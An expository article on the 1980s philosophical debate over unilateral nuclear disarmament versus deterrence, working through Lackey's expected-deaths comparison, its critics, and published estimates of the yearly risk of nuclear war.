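# Expected-Value Arguments For and Against Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament

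## The choice between deterring and disarming alone

Unilateral nuclear disarmament means one state giving up all its nuclear weapons whether or not its rival does. Nuclear deterrence means preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In the 1980s several philosophers, most of them American, disagreed about which of the two the United States should choose while the Soviet Union kept its arsenal. Douglas Lackey and Jefferson McMahan argued that disarming alone would be better than the existing policy of deterrence. Gregory Kavka and Russell Hardin were among their critics. Much of the debate compared the policies by weighting the harm of each possible disaster by its probability under each policy and favoring the policy with the lower total.

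### The standoff of the early 1980s

By 1980, the United States and the Soviet Union had been arming against each other for three decades. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), Joseph Nye, who ran American non-proliferation policy under President Carter, puts the Cold War peak at some 50,000 warheads. Relations got much worse around 1980. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, Carter declared that the United States would protect the Persian Gulf, and Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviet Union as evil, became president in 1981. The two governments did not hold another summit until 1985.

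Public attitudes toward nuclear weapons had changed more than the weapons themselves. Lackey (1986) recalls in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* that the public alarm slightly puzzled specialists, since Reagan's directives to the nuclear forces differed little from one Carter had issued in 1980. Secretary of State Alexander Haig talked in 1981 of firing nuclear warning shots, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger talked in 1982 of prevailing in a nuclear conflict. Both were restating old policy, but the public had begun to take such remarks seriously. In June 1982 some 700,000 people demonstrated in New York's Central Park.

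Philosophers took up the subject in the same years, and *Out on a Nuclear Limb* (Lackey, 1987) lists five recent anthologies of their new essays on nuclear war. Arms Control Wonk's *Morality and the Bomb* (2009) calls this the first intense moral debate on the matter in the United States since 1945. That slightly understates the debate of the 1950s, when, according to *Immoral Risks* (Lackey, 1985), the hydrogen bomb and the American threat of "massive retaliation" provoked a first wave of moral writing. The later writers had better information. Facts about weapons systems that took Lackey weeks to find in 1981 were in local libraries five years later, which made it more tempting to try to estimate the risks.

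### Policies and outcomes

American deterrence involved more than threatening to retaliate against a nuclear strike. American weapons also discouraged a conventional attack on Western Europe, because any fighting there might escalate to all-out nuclear war, and NATO commanders had to plan for using nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Both superpowers were also building counterforce weapons, which are accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles before launch. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan uses "the present policy" to mean all of this.

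Under minimum deterrence, a state would keep only the smallest arsenal that can survive an attack and retaliate, and would use it to deter only nuclear attack. Lackey treats these limits on hardware and purpose separately. Under the first, the state can still strike back after an attack but has no duplicate means of delivery. Under the second, its weapons exist only to deter a first strike, but it could still own thousands of them.

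Disarming alone also comes in more than one version. McMahan pairs it with conventional forces strong enough to resist invasion, and says this non-nuclear defence could include conscription, a territorial militia and a larger civil defence programme. Lackey states his comparison for nuclear disarmament as such. When he wrote about the smaller step of removing shorter-range nuclear weapons from Europe, he worried that a demand for bigger conventional forces would cost so much that the removal would never happen. The choice between these versions affects the risks, because a country with a strong army can still hold its border, and an enemy could then subdue it mainly through nuclear threats.

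A two-sided nuclear war is a large exchange in which both superpowers use nuclear weapons. It is the characteristic danger of deterrence, and it could begin with a deliberate first strike, a false alarm or a smaller war that escalated. If the United States had no nuclear weapons, the corresponding danger would be a one-sided nuclear attack, a nuclear strike on a state that cannot retaliate in kind. Nuclear blackmail is the use of nuclear threats, or of a few actual strikes, to force a state to give way. Soviet domination means that the Soviet Union controls the disarmed state or the world. It is also possible that none of these outcomes occurs, which matters a good deal to Kavka's side of the argument.

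A nuclear strike meant to force a surrender could be classed as either attack or blackmail. Suppose that the Soviet Union destroyed one American city and the United States then surrendered. Lackey's comparison would presumably count those deaths under one-sided attack. McMahan reserves the term "nuclear war" for extensive use of nuclear weapons with widespread destruction, and he counts a few coercive strikes among the possible harms of domination. He admits that he needs this definition, because his first four premises would presumably be false if one or two strikes counted as a nuclear war. So when McMahan says that disarming would make nuclear war less likely, he is leaving out some of the events that Lackey counts.

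### Expected deaths

The popular version of the dispute asked whether it was better to be "red" or dead. McMahan objects that no policy offers that choice, since each one only shifts the chances of Soviet domination and of nuclear war. Nye adds that a country which disarmed alone might embolden an aggressor and end up both red and dead. Probabilities therefore have to enter somewhere, and the standard way to bring them in is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Where the only thing that counts is the number of people killed, the sum is the expected deaths of a policy:

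expected deaths = (probability of outcome 1 × deaths in outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × deaths in outcome 2) + …

Lackey gives the example of a sadistic dictator who holds 100 people and offers them two lotteries. In the first, he draws one name from a hat and executes that person. In the second, he draws one of 100 numbered slips and executes everybody if a particular number comes up. Both lotteries have an expected death toll of 1, since the first is certain to kill one person and the second has a one per cent chance of killing 100. Each prisoner runs a one per cent risk either way, and Lackey sees little prudential difference between them.

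With 200 slips in the hat, the expected deaths of the second lottery fall to one half, so minimising expected deaths means choosing the lottery that might kill everyone over the one that will certainly kill someone. With 50 slips, they rise to 2 and the choice reverses. The break-even point, the probability at which the two options are equal, is one chance in 100, because the larger disaster is 100 times the size of the smaller. Lackey's case against deterrence has the same structure, with a two-sided war killing at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack.

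The example is simpler than the nuclear case in two ways. First, the prisoners know the odds exactly, whereas nobody knew the odds of nuclear war. Second, counting deaths makes the loss of all 100 prisoners 100 times as bad as the loss of one, but McMahan thinks risking the death of all differs in kind from risking the death of each, because it also puts future generations at risk.

A separate argument is that threatening civilians is wrong in itself. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the British philosopher Anthony Kenny argues that deterrence requires people in the chain of command to be willing to massacre millions of non-combatants, and that this willingness is immoral however unlikely they are to act on it. Lackey, reviewing the book, calls such a view agent-centred, since it asks each person not to be a murderer, and contrasts it with a world-centred view that compares the risks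 of deterrence with the risks of the alternatives. In *Some paradoxes of deterrence*, Kavka gives the name Wrongful Intentions Principle to a related premise, that it is wrong to form the intention to do what one knows to be wrong. He rejects it for certain cases, because an intention to retaliate can prevent the attack that would call for retaliation. If a very great harm depends on preventing that attack, he thinks forming the intention can be right even where carrying it out would be wrong. No estimate of probabilities could justify deterrence to someone who accepts Kenny's premise, but the estimates may settle the question for someone who sides with Kavka.

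### Russell's earlier weighing of the risks

Bertrand Russell compared the same dangers in the 1940s. In October 1945 he proposed a confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would have to join or face war. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, finds a utilitarian argument behind this and the similar proposals Russell made until 1948. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. According to the argument, a two-sided atomic war would be likely at some point once the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, and a one-sided war fought before then would be far smaller. If those were the only alternatives, it was better to fight the smaller war now. Lackey's own argument of the 1980s also relies on the claim that fewer people die when only one side has the bomb, but he uses it to recommend giving the bomb up.

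Lackey thinks Russell got the facts badly wrong. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, no American bomber completed its mission as planned. A preventive war would have massacred Russian civilians and brought the Red Army into Western Europe, the result Russell most wanted to avoid. The size of the stockpile was secret, so Russell could hardly have known it, but Lackey faults him for not allowing for his own ignorance. He also thinks that attacking Russia and submitting to it were never the only options.

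By 1959 Russell was urging Britain to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* he compared the superpowers to two drivers playing Chicken, each steering down the middle of the road towards the other. From best to worst, the outcomes for each driver are holding firm while the other swerves, both swerving, swerving alone, and both holding firm. Lackey credits Russell with inventing the analogy, which hundreds of game theorists later worked on. Lackey also complains that the book never considers whether two arsenals that could each survive a first strike might make war less likely, a possibility at the centre of the later dispute.

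Lackey answers the objection that a disarmed West would be open to blackmail by drawing on an essay Russell published in 1915. Russell imagines an England that disbands its army and navy after a generation of training in passive resistance. The Germans might occupy such a country but could hardly exploit it. Lackey suggests that a nation without nuclear weapons, but with conventional forces and the will to resist, might frustrate a conqueror in much the same way. Like deterrence, this strategy depends on the opponent being rational.

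### The exchange, 1980 to 1987

Kavka opened the dispute in 1980 with "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice", published in *Theory and Decision*. By McMahan's account, Kavka accepted that deterrence carries the greater chance of nuclear war, the worse disaster. He still defended deterrence because he thought it offered the better chance of avoiding both war and Soviet domination. He proposed a rule for choosing without reliable numbers, the Disaster Avoidance Principle, which makes that better chance decisive.

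Lackey's "Missiles and Morals" followed in the summer of 1982 in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. It used lives saved and lost as the main measure and concluded that deterrence failed on utilitarian grounds. A year later the same journal printed two criticisms, Hardin's "Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament" and Kavka's "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament". Hardin's title refers to mutual disarmament, an option missing from Lackey's central comparison. Lackey replied to both men in the next five pages with "Disarmament Revisited" (1983).

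McMahan's essay appeared in 1986, but he wrote it in the spring of 1983, before that issue came out. He argues with Kavka (1980) and cites Hardin only in a note, as the source of two objections. His main addition is the claim that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination above all because of its effects on future generations. Kavka (1987) revised his earlier essays in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* and devoted a chapter to criticising unilateral nuclear disarmament as an alternative to deterrence. He argued that mutual nuclear disarmament was the realistic long-run aim.

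Some of the apparent contradiction between these works arises because they compare disarming alone with different policies. Lackey condemns deterrence "in its present form", and the philosopher James Sterba notes that the armed policies in his comparison were what he called victory and détente strategies. McMahan says explicitly that he has shown, at most, that disarming alone is preferable to the present policy, and he thinks minimum deterrence might well be better than both. A small arsenal that could survive an attack and still deliver a series of counterstrikes would lower the chance of nuclear war without making blackmail more likely, and so would be better than the present policy in some respects and worse in none. He also recommends minimum deterrence as a trial, since the Soviet reaction would give some evidence of how Moscow would respond to complete disarmament.

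Kavka defended a more modest form of deterrence. A 1990 reading list, *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*'s *Prof's Choice*, describes his book as a defence of "limited" nuclear deterrence. On that description, he compares disarming alone with something close to minimum deterrence. One can consistently rank minimum deterrence first, disarming alone second and deterrence as practised last. Anyone who held that ranking would agree with Lackey and McMahan about their comparison and with Kavka about his. They would also have to grant that a successful defence of a few invulnerable submarines does not justify the counterforce missiles and battlefield weapons of the early 1980s, and that the case against those weapons is no reason to scrap the submarines.

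## Counting expected deaths: Lackey's comparison and its critics

"Missiles and Morals" compared the most likely sort of nuclear war under each policy, as Lackey explained in a summary three years later. He took this to be a two-sided war under nuclear deterrence and a one-sided attack if the United States disarmed alone. He estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. If lives saved and lost are the main test of a policy, deterrence can then be better only if an attack on a disarmed America is more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence. Lackey did not believe the chances were that far apart, and concluded that on utilitarian grounds deterrence "stood condemned".

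The argument requires only the ratio of the two death tolls and the ratio of the two probabilities, not estimates of the individual figures. Fifteen is a minimum for the ratio of deaths. If a two-sided war would kill thirty times as many people as an attack on a disarmed America, the attack would have to be more than thirty times as likely for deterrence to result in fewer expected deaths. A critic therefore has to argue that the true ratio of deaths is lower than fifteen, that an attack on a disarmed America is more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence, or that the count leaves out something important.

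### The break-even condition

Let p be the probability of a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence, and q the probability of a one-sided nuclear attack after disarming, both over the same period. Let D be the number of deaths in the one-sided attack. Then:

expected deaths under deterrence = p × 15D

expected deaths after disarming = q × D

D appears on both sides and cancels, so deterrence has fewer expected deaths only if q > 15p.

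Suppose that a two-sided war would kill 150 million people and an attack after disarming would kill 10 million. If p, the chance of a two-sided war under deterrence, is 2 per cent, deterrence has 3 million expected deaths. Disarming has more than that only if the chance of an attack after disarming is above 30 per cent.

With the same death tolls, once p exceeds one in fifteen, or about 6.7 per cent, disarming has fewer expected deaths for any value of q, even if the Soviet Union is certain to attack. If p is 7 per cent, deterrence has 10.5 million expected deaths, and disarming followed by a certain attack has 10 million. A government that minimised expected deaths would therefore accept the certain loss of 10 million people to avoid a 7 per cent chance of losing 150 million. Some readers will take that as a reason to doubt the rule, although the same reasoning implies that the two lotteries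 of Lackey's dictator are equally bad.

The result depends heavily on the factor. This table shows how low the chance of attack must be for disarming to have fewer expected deaths, for factors of 5, 15 and 50.

| Chance of two-sided war under deterrence | Factor of 5 | Factor of 15 | Factor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| 2% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 4% | 20% | 60% | any chance |
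| 10% | 50% | any chance | any chance |

Someone who puts the chance of two-sided war at 2 per cent and the chance of attack at 20 per cent should prefer disarming if the factor is 15 or 50, and deterrence if it is 5. If an attack were certain, deterrence would be preferable only if the chance of two-sided war were below 20 per cent with a factor of 5, 6.7 per cent with a factor of 15, or 2 per cent with a factor of 50.

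So far the calculation assumes that disarming removes the danger of two-sided war altogether. It might not, since an American government could rebuild its weapons in a crisis and then use them. Call the remaining probability of two-sided war r. Disarming now has fewer expected deaths if:

q + 15r < 15p, or equivalently q < 15(p − r)

If p is 4 per cent and r is 1 per cent, then under Lackey's factor disarming leads to fewer expected deaths only if the chance of attack is below 45 per cent. That limit would be 60 per cent if disarming left no risk of two-sided war, and it falls to 15 per cent if r is 3 per cent. If disarming does not reduce the chance of two-sided war, it cannot lead to fewer expected deaths. The limit also depends on the factor. With r at 1 per cent, a factor of 5 would lower the limit to 15 per cent, while with a factor of 50 disarming would lead to fewer expected deaths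 whatever the chance of attack.

The argument therefore depends on how much disarming reduces the chance of the larger war. McMahan also argues from such a reduction and does not claim that the danger would vanish. He is more cautious than Lackey about how far one risk may be raised to lower another. His rule favours a policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely, unless it makes a less bad outcome more likely by a significantly greater amount. Lackey's factor would allow the chance of attack to rise by up to fifteen percentage points for each point taken off the chance of two-sided war. The two limits are not strictly comparable, because McMahan's lesser evil is Soviet domination, and he does say that the more important it is to prevent war, the bigger the increase one should accept in the chance of the lesser evil.

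The length of the period can also change the answer. Suppose that deterrence carries a 0.2 per cent chance of two-sided war each year, and disarming a 6 per cent chance of attack. In any single year the attack is thirty times as likely as the war, so deterrence has fewer expected deaths. Over thirty years, the chances grow to about 5.8 per cent for war and 84 per cent for attack. The attack is then only about fourteen and a half times as likely, and disarming has slightly fewer expected deaths. The ratio falls because the chance of attack grows more slowly as it approaches 100 per cent, while the chance of war keeps rising almost in proportion to the number of years. The example assumes that the yearly risks stay constant and that the Soviet Union attacks at most once. The second assumption favours disarming, since a country that could not retaliate could be attacked again.

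### Whether the factor is fifteen

Population figures give a rough check on the factor of fifteen. Lackey's 1985 article gives populations of 234 million for the United States and 272 million for the Soviet Union. If a two-sided war killed half of each population, 253 million people would die, and the factor would hold only if a one-sided attack killed fewer than about 17 million people, or 7 per cent of Americans. Even if a two-sided war killed everyone in both countries and nobody elsewhere, the limit would be about 34 million, or one American in seven.

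The factor therefore depends on the one-sided attack being limited, or on the two-sided war killing a great many people in other countries. A one-sided attack might stay limited, because a disarmed country has no missiles to destroy and an attacker who wants a surrender has little reason to continue once it has one. McMahan thinks a two-sided war would be unlikely to stay limited and might kill most people in neutral countries. Nuclear winter, the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would chill the climate, could push the factor well above fifteen. The main scientific papers on it appeared in December 1983, more than a year after "Missiles and Morals".

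The comparison would change if the Soviet government were bent on destroying the United States as a society. If a one-sided attack killed half of all Americans, or 117 million people, a two-sided war would have to kill about 1.75 billion, more than a third of the people then alive, to remain fifteen times as deadly. A two-sided war seems unlikely to kill that many without a climatic disaster or a general collapse of food supplies.

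Lackey's comparison also differs from a full calculation of expected deaths because he takes the most likely war of each kind, while an expected value averages over all the wars that might happen. Suppose the most likely one-sided attack kills 10 million people and the most likely two-sided war kills 150 million, which gives a factor of fifteen. If one attack in ten would instead kill 100 million, the average attack kills 19 million and the factor drops to about eight. At p = 2 per cent, the break-even point for q then falls from 30 per cent to about 16 per cent. Unusually destructive two-sided wars would raise the factor, and limited ones would lower it. A critic can therefore accept that the typical attack would be small and still reject the factor, by arguing that rare large attacks account for most of the expected deaths.

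The factor also depends on whose deaths count. The war that kills half of both populations kills 117 million Americans, about seven times as many as an attack that kills 17 million. For someone who counts only American lives, the factor is therefore about seven, and the break-even point at p = 2 per cent falls to roughly 14 per cent. A utilitarian has to count Soviet deaths equally, and McMahan also rejects any comparison confined to the interests of Americans. But a good part of the case against deterrence rests on the Soviet deaths that American weapons would cause, so a government that cared mainly about its own citizens would find the argument much weaker.

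In his review of Kenny's book, Lackey himself describes a case in which retaliation looks defensible. He imagines a nation that can cut its chance of suffering a nuclear attack from 90 per cent to 10 per cent by building a "Retaliation Machine", which is sure to strike back. The nation has no other way to reduce the risk this much, and it will never strike first. Using the machine would not kill substantially more people than an attack on the nation without it. Lackey says many people would think it permissible to build the machine in this case.

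The example depends on the stipulation about deaths, which sets the factor at about one, so building the machine lowers expected deaths from 0.9D to 0.1D. With a factor of fifteen, the same machine would raise them to 1.5D. The break-even factor is nine. A weapon that made attack nine times less likely would be a great success by the usual standards of deterrence, but by Lackey's estimate of the death tolls it would not lower expected deaths.

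### Outcomes missing from the count

A count of deaths from two kinds of war leaves out most of what defenders of deterrence feared. Lackey concedes that his 1985 summary states the consequences only in lives, and that many people worry about other effects, such as a greater risk of nuclear blackmail. He answers that lives are the primary effects to consider, and adds that he discussed blackmail and many other consequences in "Missiles and Morals" itself and in his 1984 book, *Moral Principles and Nuclear Weapons*.

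The objection is serious for anyone who, like Kavka, wants to avoid Soviet domination as well as war. Domination without a war might add few deaths to the total, so anyone who wants to include it has to decide how many deaths it would be as bad as, and can then work out whether it changes the result. If p is 2 per cent, q is 10 per cent and an attack kills 10 million people, deterrence has 3 million expected deaths and disarming has 1 million, an advantage of 2 million for disarming. If disarming also raised the chance of Soviet domination by 40 percentage points, that added risk would outweigh the advantage if domination were worse than 5 million deaths. At p = 1 per cent the advantage is only half a million, and the same added risk would outweigh it if domination were worse than 1.25 million deaths.

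The comparison also omits conventional war, which belongs in the count even for someone who cares only about lives. If removing American nuclear weapons made a large conventional war in Europe more likely, the added expected deaths should count against disarming. With p at 2 per cent and q at 20 per cent, expected deaths are 0.2D for disarming and 0.3D for deterrence. An extra 12 per cent chance of a conventional war that killed as many people as the one-sided attack would raise the total for disarming to 0.32D, so deterrence would have fewer expected deaths.

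Counting some other omitted deaths would strengthen the case for disarming. Deterrence could fail with a strike that the victim never answers, and the deaths from that strike should count against deterrence. McMahan also argues that the superpowers' reliance on deterrence encourages other countries to build nuclear weapons. In his account, fear of the superpowers prompted China to do so, fear of China contributed to India's programme, and fear of India spurred Pakistan's. A comparison limited to Soviet and American strikes omits a nuclear war between two of those countries. American disarmament would reduce this risk only if it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and some allies might respond by building their own.

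Hardin, whose 1983 criticism has mutual disarmament in its title, holds in *Deterrence and Moral Theory* (1986) that nuclear weapons make outcomes matter more than the character of individual actions, because the worst outcome is so grievous. Someone can therefore accept Lackey's way of comparing policies and still ask why mutual disarmament is not among them.

A single state cannot choose mutual disarmament, but it can keep its weapons while it negotiates. The value of doing so depends on the chance of an agreement. Suppose that p is 4 per cent and q is 40 per cent, so that deterrence has expected deaths of 0.6D and disarming alone 0.4D, and that an early treaty would reduce the figure to 0.1D. If the chance of a treaty is 50 per cent, keeping the weapons and negotiating has expected deaths of 0.35D, which is better than disarming alone. If the chance is 20 per cent, the figure is 0.5D,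 which is worse. Negotiation can thus be the best policy even when Lackey is right that disarming alone is better than deterrence, but in this example only if the chance of a treaty is above 40 per cent.

The result also depends on the form of deterrence, since armed strategies can carry different risks of war. If an armed strategy carries a 6 per cent chance of two-sided war, disarming is better as long as the chance of attack after disarming is below 90 per cent. If the strategy carries only a 1 per cent chance of war, that threshold falls to 15 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of attack after disarming at 30 per cent should therefore rank the safer armed strategy first, disarming second and the riskier armed strategy last. In 1985 Lackey argued against finite deterrence too, but he noted that even if those arguments failed, their failure would not justify extended deterrence, which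 uses nuclear threats to protect allies.

Counting expected deaths also doesn't take into account who bears the risk. By Lackey's figures, the five countries that practised deterrence held about 1.6 billion people, a third of the world's population. The other two thirds had no nuclear weapons but would suffer from a large nuclear war. Lackey draws on the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued that imposing a risk is unfair if the victim cannot impose a similar risk in return. Lackey adds that the nuclear powers were working hard to stop other countries from ever being able to do so. This objection would still apply if deterrence led to fewer expected deaths, which is one reason Lackey moved beyond the utilitarian argument in his 1985 article.

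### The dispute over the probabilities

The most direct objection accepts the factor of fifteen but rejects Lackey's view of the probabilities. Lackey reports it as the claim that nuclear war is quite unlikely with deterrence, whereas a Soviet nuclear attack on the West is nearly certain without it. If both parts of the claim were true, the objection would succeed on his own terms. With q close to 100 per cent, deterrence has fewer expected deaths whenever p is below about 6.7 per cent, and many defenders of deterrence would have put p lower than that.

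Lackey says he has always preferred to argue at length that such estimates are false. Kenny replied to the objection by saying that nobody knows the probabilities, which Lackey thinks leaves it unanswered. Lackey seems right about that, at least for expected deaths. Someone with no idea whether an attack is fifteen times as likely as a two-sided war cannot say which policy has fewer expected deaths. Lackey therefore has a good deal to prove. He needs a reason to think the ratio is below fifteen, though he does not need exact figures.

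Lackey writes that the United States contemplated preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1948 and 1954, and against China in 1964, and decided against it mainly for military reasons. Hardin likewise reports that President Eisenhower considered a pre-emptive attack before the Soviet Union could strike the United States with nuclear weapons, and had rejected the idea by the autumn of 1954. These cases show that a nuclear power may hold back when it has the advantage. But they are awkward for Lackey, because if military obstacles stopped the Americans, their restraint offers limited reassurance to a country that, by disarming, has removed one of the largest obstacles to an attack on itself.

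A low enough p would also weaken the case for disarming, however bad a two-sided war might be. McMahan says of his own argument that if war under deterrence were very unlikely, disarming could not reduce the chance of war by much, while the chance of Soviet domination could still rise a lot. In Lackey's comparison, if p is 0.1 per cent, disarming leads to fewer expected deaths only if the chance of attack stays below 1.5 per cent.

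Lackey doubts that the risk could be so small for long. In a note to his 1985 article, he supposes that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States and that American drivers kill 20,000 people a year. At that rate, drivers would take 10,000 years to kill as many people as the nuclear winter. He asks whether anyone can honestly believe that something like the present system of deterrence would last more than 10,000 years without a catastrophe.

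A one in 10,000 chance of nuclear winter each year would give deterrence the same expected deaths as driving. Lackey's question is a fair challenge to anyone who regards the risk as negligible. But deterrence could be far more dangerous than driving and still be safer than disarming. If the yearly chance of two-sided war were one in 10,000, then by Lackey's factor, deterrence and disarming would break even at a yearly chance of attack of 0.15 per cent, so a one in 500 chance would be enough to favour deterrence.

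## How likely nuclear war was under each policy

Lackey's comparison with road deaths gives a rough idea of how large the risk of nuclear war might be, but it doesn't explain how a war would start, which McMahan does. He thinks deterrence, as the superpowers practised it, had a significant chance of leading to nuclear war within about thirty years. He gives five reasons for this, and six for thinking that unilateral disarmament would lower the chance.

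### McMahan's reasons

He first argues that because counterforce weapons are also suited to a first strike, each side's new missiles threatened the other's ability to retaliate. This gave both sides more reason to fire first and to keep building. Technological competition made this worse, because neither side dared let the other make a breakthrough alone. For example, early research on missile defence led to missiles with several separately targeted warheads, which in turn raised fears of a first strike.

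Large arsenals also made an accidental war more likely. McMahan thinks the most likely accident was a launch by a government that wrongly believed it was under attack. His fourth reason is the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, since most arguments for having a deterrent apply to any state. His last reason is mutual fear and hatred. Politicians exaggerated the enemy threat to win support for arms programmes, and he suspects that people who threaten to annihilate a population need to think of it as evil.

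Disarming would address each of these causes. The United States could no longer strike first, and the Soviet Union would lose its main target for a first strike. One of the two main competitors would leave the technological race. No American missile could go off by accident, and a Soviet missile fired by accident would not set off an exchange. The United States would meet its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which might discourage other countries from building weapons. Soviet fears would ease. The Soviet Union might also reciprocate with large cuts of its own, if only to avoid looking militaristic beside a disarmed rival. McMahan thinks Moscow would give up little by making such cuts, because many of its warheads existed to destroy American missile silos and bomber bases.

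American disarmament would bring the chance of a two-sided nuclear war close to zero unless the United States rearmed, whatever Soviet leaders thought and whether or not they reciprocated. This is a much stronger reason than easing Soviet fears or inviting reciprocal cuts, which both depend on how Soviet leaders interpret the gesture. They might see it as weakness or a trick.

The possibility of rearmament also creates a danger, because the Soviet Union might attack to prevent it. McMahan replies that the Soviet Union would have to destroy all of the many nuclear reactors in the United States, and that the resulting worldwide fallout would deter it. But it seems the Soviet Union could attack only the reprocessing plants, which are needed to make bombs from reactor fuel and are far fewer than the reactors.

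The five reasons apply less strongly to minimum deterrence. A few submarines would offer few targets for a first strike but would still carry some risk of accidental launch.

### Whether deterrence prevented war

Nye credits nuclear deterrence with contributing to the longest period without war between great powers since the modern state system began four centuries ago. He compares nuclear weapons to a crystal ball because they let leaders foresee how destructive a war would be. If the leaders of August 1914 could have seen 1918, with tens of millions dead and four empires destroyed, they might not have gone to war.

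Sharon Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, objects that this kind of argument assumes leaders avoided war because of how they practised deterrence. The alternative, which she takes from political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, is that they were lucky. Both explanations could be partly true. Fear of nuclear war may have made leaders cautious, and luck may have saved them when caution was not enough.

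Even if Nye is right, disarming would not necessarily make a two-sided nuclear war more likely, since such a war requires two nuclear powers. Deterrence may instead have prevented a conventional war between the superpowers, or a nuclear attack on a country that could not retaliate. Nye's claim is therefore a reason to raise the chance of attack after disarming and to include deaths from conventional war in the expected-deaths calculation. McMahan answers that the Soviet Union would have no defensive reason to attack a disarmed United States, so the most plausible motive would be coercion.

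### How yearly risks add up

A small yearly risk can become a large one over several decades. If the risk of war is the same every year, then:

chance of at least one war in n years = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to McMahan's thirty-year period. The last column gives the chance of avoiding nuclear war for forty years, roughly the length of the Cold War.

| Yearly risk | Chance of war within 30 years | Chance of 40 years without war |
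|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 96% |
| 0.23% | 6.7% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 82% |
| 1% | 26% | 67% |
| 2% | 45% | 45% |
| 5% | 79% | 13% |

A yearly risk of about 0.23 per cent adds up to one in fifteen over thirty years, the threshold at which Lackey's factor favours disarming even if an attack is certain to follow. Yearly risks of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent fall on opposite sides of that threshold, though many people would call both "very unlikely". Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, warns that even a one in 1,000 yearly chance adds up in the long run. Over a century it comes to about 9.5 per cent.

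Nye objects to calculating the risk of nuclear war as if each year's risk were independent. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". Nye thinks predictions like this overlook how events in one year can change the odds in the next. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, made war more likely in 1962, but it also frightened the leaders involved and they learned from it, which made war less likely in 1963.

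The objection is right about the coin flips, but it doesn't stop risks from accumulating. The chance of avoiding war for n years is always:

(1 − risk in year 1) × (1 − risk in year 2) × … × (1 − risk in year n)

Here each year's risk is the chance of war in that year, given that none has happened before. The formula holds even if one year affects the next, but Nye's objection does rule out assuming that the risk will stay the same every year.

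Year-to-year changes in the annual risk of nuclear war alone make little difference to the total risk over several decades. If one year in ten carries a 9.1 per cent risk and the other nine carry 0.1 per cent each, the average is 1 per cent a year. The total risk over thirty years is then about 27 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for a steady 1 per cent a year.

A lasting fall in the annual risk of nuclear war greatly reduces the total risk. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), Nye quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1 per cent this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total for all time is about 5 per cent. With that total and Lackey's factor of fifteen, deterrence would have fewer expected deaths than disarming if the chance of attack after disarming were above roughly 75 per cent.

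But Garwin's assumption is demanding, because it requires the risk to fall to about one in 65,000 by the thirtieth year. The tension of the early 1980s, two decades after the Cuban crisis, suggests that leaders do not keep learning fast enough for that. The war in Ukraine suggests the same. According to Bunn, American agencies estimated in 2022 that Vladimir Putin was 50 per cent likely to use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

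### Numerical estimates

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases. An alternative is to break the path to war into steps, some of which have happened. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, did this in 2008 for a crisis like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in about fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year. One of the three became a crisis, which gives a probability of about one third. No record exists for the two remaining steps, the first use of a nuclear weapon and escalation to full-scale war, so he gave each a probability of 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying the four figures gives a risk of full-scale war from such a crisis of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year.

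Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*) approve of the method but think Hellman should have used ranges for the first two steps as well, because with slightly different luck there might have been one such event, or five. They compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but declined to estimate the total risk because it would take too much guesswork.

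Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a different route to war, in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause a failure. In the American system, a warning from one sensor leads to a first conference of officers, and confirmation by a second type of sensor leads to another. If the officers are confident that the attack is real, a third conference brings in the president. Between 1977 and 1983, officers held 43 to 255 conferences of the first kind each year, and either none or two of the second. No American conference of the third kind is publicly known.

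They combined these rates with estimates of how often crises occur, how often officers would pass an alarm upward and how often leaders would launch. Because most of the inputs were uncertain, they ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range of values. The median risk was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean 2 per cent, with 90 per cent of results between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent. An expected-value calculation for a single year should use the mean, which is higher because a minority of the runs gave very large risks.

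The study is unusually relevant to this debate because its alarm figures come from the years in which philosophers began it. Its weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch in response to an alarm. No leader has done so, and Barrett and colleagues know of only one case, in 1995, in which an American or Russian leader explicitly considered it. For events that have never happened, they start by treating every probability as equally likely and then adjust for the cases observed. With so few cases, this method produces high figures. For example, zero launches in one case would give an average estimate of one in three. On the other hand, the study leaves out deliberate attacks and many other ways a war could start.

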